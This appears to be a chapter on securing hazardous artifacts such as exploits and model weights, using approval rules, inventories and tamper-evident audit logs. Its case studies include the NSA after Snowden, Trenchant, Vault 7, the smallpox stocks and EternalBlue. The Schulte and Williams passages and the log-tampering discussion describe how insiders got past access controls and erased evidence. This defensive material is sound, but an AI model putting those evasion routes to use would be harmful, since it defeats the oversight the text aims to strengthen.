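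From her own share, Ann knows only that the line has height 0 at x = 1. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 0, 1 with a slope of 10, 2 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 1. Each of the 11 possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Because the computer chose the slope at random from 0 to 10, all 11 secrets remain equally likely, and Ann knows no more about the secret than someone without a share.

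Real keys need a much larger prime number than 11, but the method is the same. Sharing also protects against accidents, since Ben and Cara can still recover the key if Ann loses her share. To require three people instead of two, the computer uses a quadratic curve, which takes three points to determine.

Splitting a key into shares protects it only while the shares are separate. Anyone who combines them on an ordinary computer can save the whole key and use it alone later. A company should therefore create and recombine the key inside a hardware security module, so that nobody sees it.

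### How much a second approver helps

Suppose 100 people can each copy a model's weights alone, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one of them turns malicious that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

If copying takes two people, a theft needs at least two malicious people. If each of 100 people independently has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious, the chance that at least one does is about 9.52%. The chance that exactly one does is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹⁹, or about 9.06%, which leaves a chance of about 0.46% that two or more do.

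| People with access | Chance of at least one malicious person | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |

When 100 people have access, requiring a second approver reduces the risk about twentyfold. Cutting access to ten people instead reduces it about tenfold. The two measures work well together because having a tenth as many people reduces the number of possible pairs 110-fold, from 4,950 to 45.

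The 0.1% figure is an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate. The calculation also understates the protection two-person control provides, because it assumes that malicious people always find and trust each other. In practice, a thief who tries to recruit a colleague risks being reported.

Other assumptions make two-person control look better. The figures cover a single year, but a malicious employee may stay for many. If none of them ever left or got caught, the chance of having at least two among the 100 would reach about 26% after ten years. People may also turn malicious for a shared reason, such as a round of layoffs, or a foreign state may use one custodian it has recruited to find another with debts.

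The calculation also assumes that an honest approver never approves a theft. If a lone thief has a 5% chance of deceiving the approver, the risk rises by 9.06% × 0.05, or about 0.45 percentage points, which doubles it. At a 20% chance, the total risk would be about 2.3%, and reducing access to ten people would have lowered the risk more than adding the approver.

A Sophos blog post says that Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, tricked colleagues into giving him their passwords while he was a system administrator. Snowden has denied this. Coercion can have the same result as deception. A manager can press a junior employee to approve a request, or a foreign state can threaten an approver's family.

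Approvers also stop paying attention when nearly every request is legitimate. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles before take-off. A member of the flight crew inspected a missile, but only on the wing that carried unarmed ones. Nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.

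A company can help its approvers by keeping requests rare and specific, so that they have time to ask why each one is necessary. Someone who sees 50 a day will probably approve them all. Strict approval also causes delays, for example when a training run fails at night and no approver is awake. Emergency access can solve this if using it immediately alerts other people and the access expires within hours.

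### The NSA's reforms after Snowden

Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million documents, according to a 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General. The NSA responded with 40 measures called Secure the Net, and by June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete.

Congress asked for an independent check. The auditors chose the seven of the 40 measures they thought mattered most for controlling insiders, and visited four sites. Government Executive (2017) reported their findings after a freedom of information request led to the release of a redacted version.

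| Measure | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Give system administrators different levels of access according to their tasks | Effective |
| Count the system administrators | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly effective |
| Require a two-stage login for system administration | Partly effective |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effective |
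| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not effective |

The two-person rule was weakest inside the rooms. Staff followed consistent procedures for authorising entry, but the auditors found unlocked server racks in Texas, Utah and at a laboratory in North Carolina. They also thought the NSA supervised people and equipment there too loosely. Someone who had entered with a colleague could therefore have reached a server while the colleague was looking elsewhere. Locking the racks and requiring a second person's approval to get the key would have made this harder.

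Before the leak, the NSA also didn't know how many privileged users it had, meaning people with more access than ordinary work requires. It had tracked them on a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce for the auditors. After the leak, it withdrew some people's privileges and made them reapply. It reported the resulting number as a reduction, but the auditors thought that number should have been the starting point for a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

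Much the same happened with the people allowed to move data on removable media. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the agency made everyone reapply, compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate it couldn't support, and counted the difference as a reduction. The number of approved people then rose over the next 12 months. More staff may have needed this access as the agency's work changed, but each addition gave a malicious employee another possible accomplice or another person to deceive.

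The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently, and called its progress "a good news story". It also objected that no measure could remove the insider threat entirely. The auditors accepted both points but still thought the agency should have decided in advance how to measure success. This seems right, because the NSA had counted some measures as complete when they were only partly in place. The audit is less informative about how much danger remained, because the auditors didn't choose the four sites as a representative sample and the public version leaves out the numbers of privileged users.

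The Department of Defense Inspector General's heavily redacted follow-up, *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), recommended that the NSA's director check whether the measures reported as complete had met their goals. It listed that recommendation as unresolved, meaning the agency had not agreed to it or had not proposed an adequate response.

### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Williams stole exploits from the contractor Trenchant, the hacking division of L3Harris. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining a company that became part of Trenchant. According to The Palm Bayer's *Sold to Russia*, prosecutors said he had "full access" to Trenchant's secure networks in Washington and Sydney, including those with no internet connection. His lawyer told the court that he could access all of the company's products.

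He apparently needed nobody else's help or approval. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* (2026), he copied code from the isolated network to a portable hard drive and moved it to a personal computer, where he removed anything that identified him or Trenchant. He then sent the code to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and sells exploits.

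Williams made his first deal in April 2022, for about $240,000, under the name John Taylor. A contract in December 2023 promised him $2 million for a single tool. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia reports in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that he sold eight components under contracts worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million. Some contracts also paid him to keep an exploit working after the sale. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but still sold them at least one more tool.

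In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company had made Williams general manager that month, and it had him oversee the employee who ran the internal investigation. The investigation found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had connected an isolated device to the internet. The company later fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denied stealing anything. Zero Day reported that, according to prosecutors, Williams stood by while the subordinate took the blame for what Williams had done.

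Williams kept selling during the FBI's separate investigation. In June 2025 he agreed to supply another tool for $500,000, and he delivered it days before he met with agents. He told them in July that a thief had most likely copied the code to something like an external drive, as he had done himself. He confessed in August when they confronted him with evidence.

Williams pleaded guilty that October to two counts of theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors asked for nine years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to 87 months, followed by three years of supervised release. The court later set his total restitution at $11.3 million. Prosecutors had wanted $35 million, based on his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth.

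Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that Williams had sold those he thought "least likely to create harm". That was a weak defence, because Williams couldn't control who got them next. The US Treasury said Operation Zero had resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user.

Requiring a second person's approval for every copy to a drive would have forced Williams to deceive, pressure or recruit someone. But he could have pressured a subordinate more easily than a peer, so the approver would have had to report to someone outside his control, perhaps in L3Harris's own security department. Even this would not have stopped him from recreating code from memory.

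Separating duties would more clearly have helped in the investigation. L3Harris could have brought in investigators from outside Trenchant and treated everyone with access to the stolen component, including the general manager, as a suspect. That might have caught him before the sale in June 2025, though it could not have recovered the tools he had already sold.

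## Inventories and audit trails

Williams had been selling Trenchant's exploits for about two and a half years before the company learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. A plutonium plant tries to detect theft sooner by regularly comparing its stock with its records. An archive of code can also keep an inventory, a list of what it holds and where. But the inventory stays correct when a thief copies a file, so the archive also needs an audit trail, a protected record of who did what to which artifact, and when.

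### Counting plutonium and counting files

A nuclear plant keeps separate accounts for each area of the site and closes them at regular intervals. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the calculation, which in plain words is:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Staff at nuclear plants take the opening stock, additions and removals from the records, and count or measure the closing stock. They then subtract the closing stock from the amount the records show should be there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants in the United States, calls the result the inventory difference.

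In an area that handles only sealed items, such as fuel rods, the difference between the recorded and measured stock should be exactly zero, and anything else means a mistake or a loss. In an area that handles powder or liquid, staff expect a small difference because no measurement is perfect and some material sticks to the equipment. They estimate the uncertainty of the whole balance and test whether it could explain the difference. If the uncertainty is about 1 kilogram, a shortage of 4 kilograms needs investigating, but one of half a kilogram probably doesn't. A thief could exploit this by taking a little at a time.

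The invented figures below compare a theft of plutonium with a theft of malware samples, and ignore measurement errors.

| | Plutonium (kilograms) | Malware samples (files) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 | 10,000 |
| Receipts | 120 | 450 |
| Shipments or deletions | 110 | 50 |
| Expected closing stock | 510 | 10,400 |
| Theft | 4 removed | 4,000 copied |
| Actual closing stock | 506 | 10,400 |
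| Unaccounted for | 4 | 0 |

The malware archive's inventory still matches its holdings even though the thief copied more than a third of the collection, because copying leaves the originals in place. Sending a sample to another laboratory doesn't reduce the stock either, so only deletions count as removals.

Counting files still helps staff find a lost backup drive or an unauthorised deletion. They can also find altered files by recomputing each file's hash. RAND recommends a central inventory of the models a company has in production and regular hash checks of the weights, since a saboteur might change a model instead of stealing it.

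An archive could approximate a nuclear material balance by comparing the data its storage system sends out with the amount approved jobs should have read. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and approved jobs loaded them three times in a day, the system should have sent out about 6 terabytes. If it sent out 8, something loaded the weights without approval, or a job crashed and restarted. Staff would have to learn how much variation is normal, as staff at nuclear plants do when they account for powder. This check wouldn't catch someone who copied the weights from a machine that had loaded them legitimately, and the theft of a 100-kilobyte exploit would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

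### Select agents and the forgotten smallpox vials

A laboratory that grows microbes has a problem similar to a code archive's, because someone can take a droplet from a vial, put the vial back and grow more. US rules therefore require records of people as well as vials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.17 Records* requires a registered laboratory to record each stored select agent's name and strain, how much it acquired, when and from whom, and which freezer holds the agent. It must also record who took the agent out, who returned it, what they used it for and what finally happened to it. The laboratory must keep a separate log of everyone who enters the area, with the date, the time and the name of any escort.

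According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, each sample in long-term storage should match a written record, and inspectors may check. The laboratory must explain any discrepancy in writing. The inventory of living agents covers only long-term storage, so it excludes cultures that scientists are currently growing. For toxins, which don't reproduce, the laboratory must also record the current amount, for example in milligrams.

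These rules help only if someone knows that the material exists. On 1 July 2014 a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist found 12 boxes that weren't his while clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland. They held 327 vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reported that the virus was live.

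The agency's own review, FDA (2016), found that the labels dated from about 1946 to 1964, before the building existed. It could not establish who made the vials or how they reached the room. Several laboratories had shared the room since 1992, and no single person was responsible for everything in it. The FDA had not made a full inventory in 1980, when the world's remaining smallpox virus was supposed to be at two official laboratories, or in 2003, when the select agent programme took effect. Asking scientists to list their own stocks in those years might not have helped, since nobody thought the boxes were theirs.

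The records were much better once the vials reached the NIH official responsible for select agents. He started a form to document each transfer and locked the vials in a BSL-3 laboratory. Door logs indicated that nobody entered it until investigators arrived six days later. But five hours had passed between the discovery and the first call to him, and a manager had carried the box over by hand, contrary to the packaging guidelines. The door logs covered only those six days out of at least half a century. Without an earlier inventory, nobody could check whether the boxes had once held more vials.

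The FDA now requires scientists who leave a laboratory to hand over or destroy their hazardous material, and puts one named person in charge of each storage unit. After unsecured vials of smallpox virus were found at NIH, the FDA searched all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing dangerous. Even a search like that may miss something. *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (Reardon, 2014) quotes the virologist Peter Jahrling, who said that disorganised scientists could have left samples in unexpected places and that "you could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it".

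A code archive can adopt the same rules for departing staff and shared storage. Searching is easier, because a program can compare the hash of every file on a network with a list of known artifacts. But the program can't match a file that someone has compressed, encrypted or changed by a single byte, and it can't search an unplugged drive.

### What to record

Each entry in an audit trail should let an investigator reconstruct one action without relying on anyone's memory. The example below records an analyst copying a malware sample to a test machine.

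| Field | Example | Why the archive needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | J. Ortiz, using her own account | To connect the action with one person |
| Artifact hash | 9f3c… | To identify the exact file, even if someone renames it |
| Action | Copy | To distinguish copying from reading, running, altering or deleting |
| Purpose | Scanner test, request 4127 | To compare the action with the original request |
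| Approver | M. Lindqvist | To find out who agreed to it |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:42 UTC | To put events in order |
| Destination | Test machine 7 | To find the copy later and delete it |

Software should fill in as many of these fields as possible. It should take the time from the log server because users can change the clocks on their own machines. The purpose field contains only what Ortiz wrote in her request, so a reviewer may need to check it. If staff share passwords, the first field is almost worthless.

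The archive should also record failed attempts and the actions of automated programs. Backup software may read every file each night, so a thief using its account would be hard to notice. Each automated account therefore needs a named person responsible for it. When someone compresses a model's weights, the new file has a new hash, and the log entry should include both hashes. Otherwise an investigator tracing the original file will lose track of the compressed copy.

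An audit trail is sensitive too, because a spy could use it to locate the best exploits and identify the employees who can reach them. The select agent rules require controlled access to records and a way to verify that the records are authentic. A code archive might let a small security team search the whole log, let managers see entries for their own projects, and let employees see entries about themselves. Searches of the log should also be logged, because someone on the security team might look up a colleague out of curiosity.

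The select agent regulation requires laboratories to keep records for three years, which the Federal Select Agent Program counts from the final disposition of the material, such as its destruction. The same starting point makes sense for code, because an archive that counted from the date of each entry could delete the record of a copy while the copy was still dangerous. A million entries of 500 bytes each take up only about half a gigabyte, so employees' privacy is a stronger reason to delete old entries than storage space.

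### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The people who run an archive should not be able to alter its audit trail. They can usually reach every file, and a dishonest administrator would want to remove the evidence of what they did. The archive can immediately send each entry to a separate server, run by another team, that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to existing ones. That server also has administrators, so the archive needs a way to detect whether they have tampered with the log.

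A hash chain is the simplest way to make changes to an audit log detectable. The server hashes the first entry, then hashes the result together with the second entry, and so on, so each hash depends on every entry up to that point. If an administrator changes the second entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who wrote down the latest hash last week can recompute the chain up to that point and see that the result no longer matches.

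An administrator of a hash-chained log could change an entry, recompute all the later hashes and leave a chain that looks perfect. Someone outside the administrator's control, such as an auditor, must therefore hold a copy of a recent hash. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes long, so an archive can send it to an inspector or even print it in a newspaper.

To confirm that the first of 1,048,576 entries belongs to a chain, an auditor needs all the later entries, about 524 megabytes at 500 bytes each. The auditor would also see what hundreds of other employees had been doing.

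A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has four entries, with hashes a, b, c and d. The server hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get the root, a single hash for the whole log.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the server gives the auditor that entry and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor takes three steps:

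1. Hash the entry to get c.
2. Hash c and d together to get cd.
3. Hash ab and cd together, and compare the result with the saved root.

If the result matches, the entry was in the log when the server computed that root, and nobody has changed it since. Forging a match would require finding different data with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

Each extra level of pairing doubles the number of entries the log can hold and adds one hash to the proof. A log of eight entries needs a proof of three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor sees only one complete entry, but if entries are short and predictable, someone could guess the text of a neighbouring entry and check the guess against its hash. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

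The log's root changes each time the server adds entries. A similar short proof can show that the new log still begins with all the old entries in the same order. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to help detect fraudulent website certificates.

Neither method can reveal an event that the archive never recorded. If the software doesn't log copies to removable drives, for example, the Merkle tree will have no record of them. The hashes also can't show whether an entry was accurate when it was written. If the archive sends out a root once an hour, an administrator has up to an hour to change an entry before anyone outside has evidence of the original, and sending roots more often shortens this period. Logging a routine entry every minute, even when nothing is happening, helps reveal when someone has switched the log off.

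A dishonest administrator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the inspector and the other to the security team. The inspector and the team can discover this by comparing the roots of their versions. A root can prove that an entry has changed but can't be used to recover the original, so the archive needs a separate copy of the log.

### The CIA's Vault 7 loss

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools and began publishing documents about them under the name Vault 7. That October the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. Senator Ron Wyden obtained redacted excerpts of the report from the Justice Department after they had been used as evidence in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

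The task force estimated the loss at 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, equivalent to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text. It believed WikiLeaks had all the data from two systems, one for storing source code and one for sharing notes and documents. By the time of the report, WikiLeaks had published detailed descriptions of 35 tools.

The tools came from DevLAN, a software development network at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. Units in the agency had set up their own "mission systems" like this one to work faster and to get functions that the central IT department didn't provide. The agency monitored users on its main office network but let these units largely decide how to police themselves, so it watched DevLAN, where it built cyber weapons, less closely than its office computers.

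DevLAN had no user activity monitoring and no robust audit records for its servers. Users shared administrators' passwords, so better records might still have shown only which account someone had used. The network also lacked compartments, so a person who needed one tool could reach many others. The center had also failed to prepare measures to limit the damage if its tools became public.

The CIA had discussed better auditing before the theft. The task force said monitoring had been slow to reach mission systems because of "resource choices and cultural resistance." It thought blaming the center's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft, would be unfair. It also found that no single officer had the power to keep all the agency's systems secure. Its recommendations included dividing the tools, the knowledge about them and the people who worked on them into compartments.

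The agency had also missed warnings about people. Its medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices didn't always share what they knew with one another or with managers. Its reviews of people with special computer privileges focused on the office network and left out the developers who built the tools.

### The prosecution of Joshua Schulte

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, described Joshua Schulte's theft in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (2024). Schulte had worked at the center as a developer since 2012 and for a time administered one of its servers. In March 2016, managers moved him to another branch after disputes with a colleague. The next month, he used his administrator privileges to give himself control of a project he had been removed from. The CIA noticed, warned him, and transferred administrator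 privileges from the developers to another division.

But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on a server before he lost those privileges, and it was still running. On 20 April, after the other developers had left, he used it to restore his access and copy backups of the center's entire tool development archives. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. Prosecutors said he sent the data to WikiLeaks from home and wiped his computer's drives on 5 May.

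The CIA had spotted the misuse of privileges but had not closed the open session. An archive that withdraws someone's access therefore has to end all of that person's open sessions as well as change their permissions. Sending log entries to a separate server would also have helped, because copies would have survived even if Schulte deleted the local files. Those copies might not have stopped the theft that evening, but the agency could have learned of it the next day, and the task force would probably have had a much narrower estimate of the loss.

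The missing records also caused difficulty in court. At the second trial, prosecutors explained that certain log files were gone, so an expert witness could describe only what files of that type normally contain. Schulte, who represented himself, argued that "hundreds of people had access" to the data and that the government had made him a scapegoat, according to TRT World's *Ex-staffer convicted in 'biggest theft' of secret info in CIA history*. A complete log with individual accounts would have answered this most directly, but the prosecutors had to rely on other traces.

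His first trial ended in March 2020 with convictions for contempt of court and lying to investigators. The jury couldn't agree on the espionage and hacking charges, and it is unclear how much the missing logs contributed to that. In July 2022 a second jury convicted him on nine counts. The judge later threw out an obstruction conviction but upheld the other eight, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). A third jury found him guilty in September 2023 of crimes involving images of child sexual abuse, which the FBI had found on his computer.

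In February 2024 the judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for all these crimes together. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called it the longest sentence so far for disclosing national defence information outside traditional spying. Prosecutors put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Monitoring staff and reading the logs

The CIA's case supports recording every use of its hacking tools, but it doesn't justify recording everything an archive's employees do. Monitoring software can capture keystrokes, private messages and screenshots. Most of this is unrelated to the artifacts, and employees who feel watched may leave or find ways around the monitoring.

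The law may also limit monitoring. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had recorded his private messages at work. The Romanian courts had failed to establish whether the company had told him in advance about the nature and extent of its monitoring. An archive can intrude less by logging only what people do with its artifacts, so that the log records someone opening an exploit but not that person's email. If it also makes more detailed recordings, it can delete them after a few months and keep the basic log entries for years.

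It is harder to decide how far to combine logs with other information about a person. Schulte's managers knew about his dispute with a colleague, and the task force regretted that offices hadn't put such signs together. But it included the medical office among those that should communicate better, and employees who expect their doctor to talk to security may stop asking for help. The organisation would then have less information about the people it most needs to worry about. A reasonable compromise is for the medical office to report a specific danger without sharing its files with the insider-risk team.

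A detailed log also prevents little if nobody reads it. If an archive records 1,048,576 entries in a year, or about 2,870 a day, a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need nearly 24 hours to read one day's entries. Reading a random 1% would take about a quarter of an hour, but the reader would have only a 1% chance of seeing any trace of a theft that left a single entry, and about a 40% chance if it left 50.

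Software has to pick out the log entries that deserve attention. Several of Schulte's actions on 20 April were rare enough to justify an immediate alarm, including restoring revoked privileges and deleting hundreds of logs. Alarms for such actions produce fewer false accusations than software that scores employees for unusual behaviour, because honest staff seldom have a reason to take these actions without a request on file.

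People can still misjudge an alarm. In late 2013 intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. The company's security systems had detected some of their activity, but Target later acknowledged that its staff had reviewed it and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. Auditors found a related weakness at the NSA, where technology for monitoring privileged users was ineffective even after the Snowden leak. An archive can test its own response by having someone copy a harmless decoy file without approval and timing how long it takes anyone to call.

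## Keeping, disclosing or destroying the material

An archive pays for guards, approvals and logs for as long as it holds a hazardous artifact. The owner can end that cost by destroying the artifact. A software flaw can also be disclosed to whoever can repair it, after which it gradually becomes less useful to attackers. A company or museum usually decides alone what to do. A board of agencies decides about flaws that the US government finds, and the world's governments decide together about the last official stocks of smallpox virus.

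### The smallpox stocks

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples of variola, the virus that causes it, or sent them to one of two repositories, at the CDC in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. WHO originally planned to destroy both stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, but the United States and other developed countries wanted them for research.

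The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, has postponed destruction ever since. Its resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention". In 2011 the United States asked for another five years, while Iran led the countries that wanted the virus destroyed. KFF reported that the Assembly settled on three years after two days of argument. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) records that the Assembly also reaffirmed its earlier decisions on destruction. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, and it plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner.

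A committee of scientists advises WHO on the stocks of variola virus. It oversees all research with the live virus and the distribution of its DNA to other laboratories, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO inspects each repository every two years. According to a WHO summary, inspectors who visited Atlanta in April and May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for an action plan on other points.

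People who want to keep the remaining stocks of smallpox virus say they are needed to develop better vaccines, drugs and tests in case the disease returns. Scientists can't try a smallpox drug on patients because there are none. Before the FDA approved the drug tecovirimat in 2018, researchers tested it on animals infected with related viruses and on live smallpox virus in the laboratory. People who want to destroy the stocks reply that this research has already achieved its aims and that the stocks could start an outbreak. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox, almost certainly from a laboratory on the floor below hers, and became the last person known to die of it.

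Destroying the official stocks of variola, the smallpox virus, would once have nearly ended the risk, but scientists can now build a closely related virus from its genetic sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team led by David Evans published its reconstruction of one such relative, horsepox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. The work reportedly cost about $100,000. Variola's own sequence has been public since the 1990s and can't be withdrawn from circulation. It is about 186,000 letters long and fits in 47 kilobytes. WHO limits how much of variola's DNA laboratories outside the official repositories may hold, but it relies on them to comply.

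Synthesis also weakens the case for retention, because scientists could in principle rebuild the virus. Destroying the stocks would still remove the risk of an accident or theft at the two repositories, but not the risk from a secret stock, a synthetic virus or another forgotten box like the one in Maryland. Deleting an exploit from an archive has a similarly limited effect if someone else has a copy or can rediscover the flaw.

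### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a US agency discovers a software flaw, it can tell the maker so it can be fixed for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign computers. The government decides between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which an "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. The government published the full rules only in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described their publication as a response to demands for openness after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools.

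The charter, the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), applies to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. It sets out these steps:

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | An agency describes the flaw and the affected products, and recommends disclosure or restriction | As soon as practicable |
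| Notification | The secretariat, which the NSA runs, tells the other agencies | One business day |
| Response | Agencies with an interest agree or object | Five business days |
| Discussion | Agencies that disagree look for a compromise | Seven business days |
| Decision | The Equities Review Board seeks consensus and votes if it can't reach one | Monthly meetings, or sooner |
| Disclosure | An agency tells the software's maker | Seven business days if possible |
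| Review | The board reconsiders each flaw it has kept | Every year |

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. They include the CIA and the Department of Defense, which exploit flaws, and the Treasury, Commerce and Energy departments, which have more reason to want them fixed. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these against the intelligence or evidence the flaw could provide and whether the government has another way to get it. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. The board can choose something between secrecy and disclosure, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling users how to protect themselves without explaining why.

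The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But the board never reviews some flaws, because agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can exempt them. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked an office party in San Bernardino, California. The bureau declined to submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

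The public can't easily check how often the board chooses secrecy. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own internal review. The other 9% included flaws that makers had fixed before the NSA told them. The percentage also gives a minor flaw in an obscure program the same weight as a serious one in Windows. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws through the VEP in fiscal year 2023, but it didn't publish how many it kept. Ten of the 39 had first come before the board in an earlier year, which suggests that the annual review sometimes reverses a decision.

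Much of the argument for secrecy depends on how soon someone else will find the same flaw. In a RAND study of exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the figure at 15% to 20% for reported flaws in browsers and phone software. If the yearly rate stayed constant, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within five years would be about 25% at RAND's rate and 56% at 15%. The two studies sampled different kinds of flaw, so both could be right. AI models that find thousands of flaws have probably made rediscovery faster since then.

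### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files. An attacker could use it to take over an unpatched machine without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft about it. Former NSA employees described the intelligence the exploit produced as exceptional.

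The Shadow Brokers started releasing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the group published one of the stolen tools, an exploit called EternalBlue. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The United States later blamed North Korea for the attack. In June, the NotPetya malware, which the US government blamed on Russia's military, spread partly through the same exploit and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage.

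The case weakens the argument for retention, but early disclosure might not have prevented every such attack. WannaCry's victims hadn't installed a patch that was nearly two months old, and attackers can study any patch to find the flaw it repairs. But if the NSA had told Microsoft years earlier, people would have replaced or updated many of the vulnerable machines by 2017. Criminals would also have had to build their own exploit instead of downloading one the NSA had refined for years.

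Retaining EternalBlue might still have been worthwhile if the NSA had kept it secret. Nobody outside the government can compare the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya with the attacks that intelligence gathered through the exploit may have prevented. But the case for keeping a flaw depends on the agency's ability to protect it, and intelligence agencies have a poor record of doing so. One of the VEP's criteria is how likely attackers are to discover or acquire knowledge of a flaw. The board could read "acquire" to include theft from the government's own archive, and give more weight to disclosure when the agency holding the exploit has weak controls.

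An agency can also limit the damage from a leak by planning for disclosure. Seven months passed between the first Shadow Brokers release and Microsoft's patch. It isn't publicly known when the NSA realised that the thieves had EternalBlue, so part of this delay may have been unavoidable. But if an agency prepares a technical report for the software's maker when it first decides to keep a flaw secret, it can send the report on the day it suspects a leak.

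### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

In 2026 two private companies faced a similar decision about flaws that no single manufacturer could fix. On 2 December the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The three said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate advisory that day, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA called the discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat", and told the owners of national security systems to isolate anything they couldn't upgrade immediately.

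Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect the government's post-quantum standards, newer methods of encryption and digital signature designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. American and British authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

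The companies didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and added safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks.

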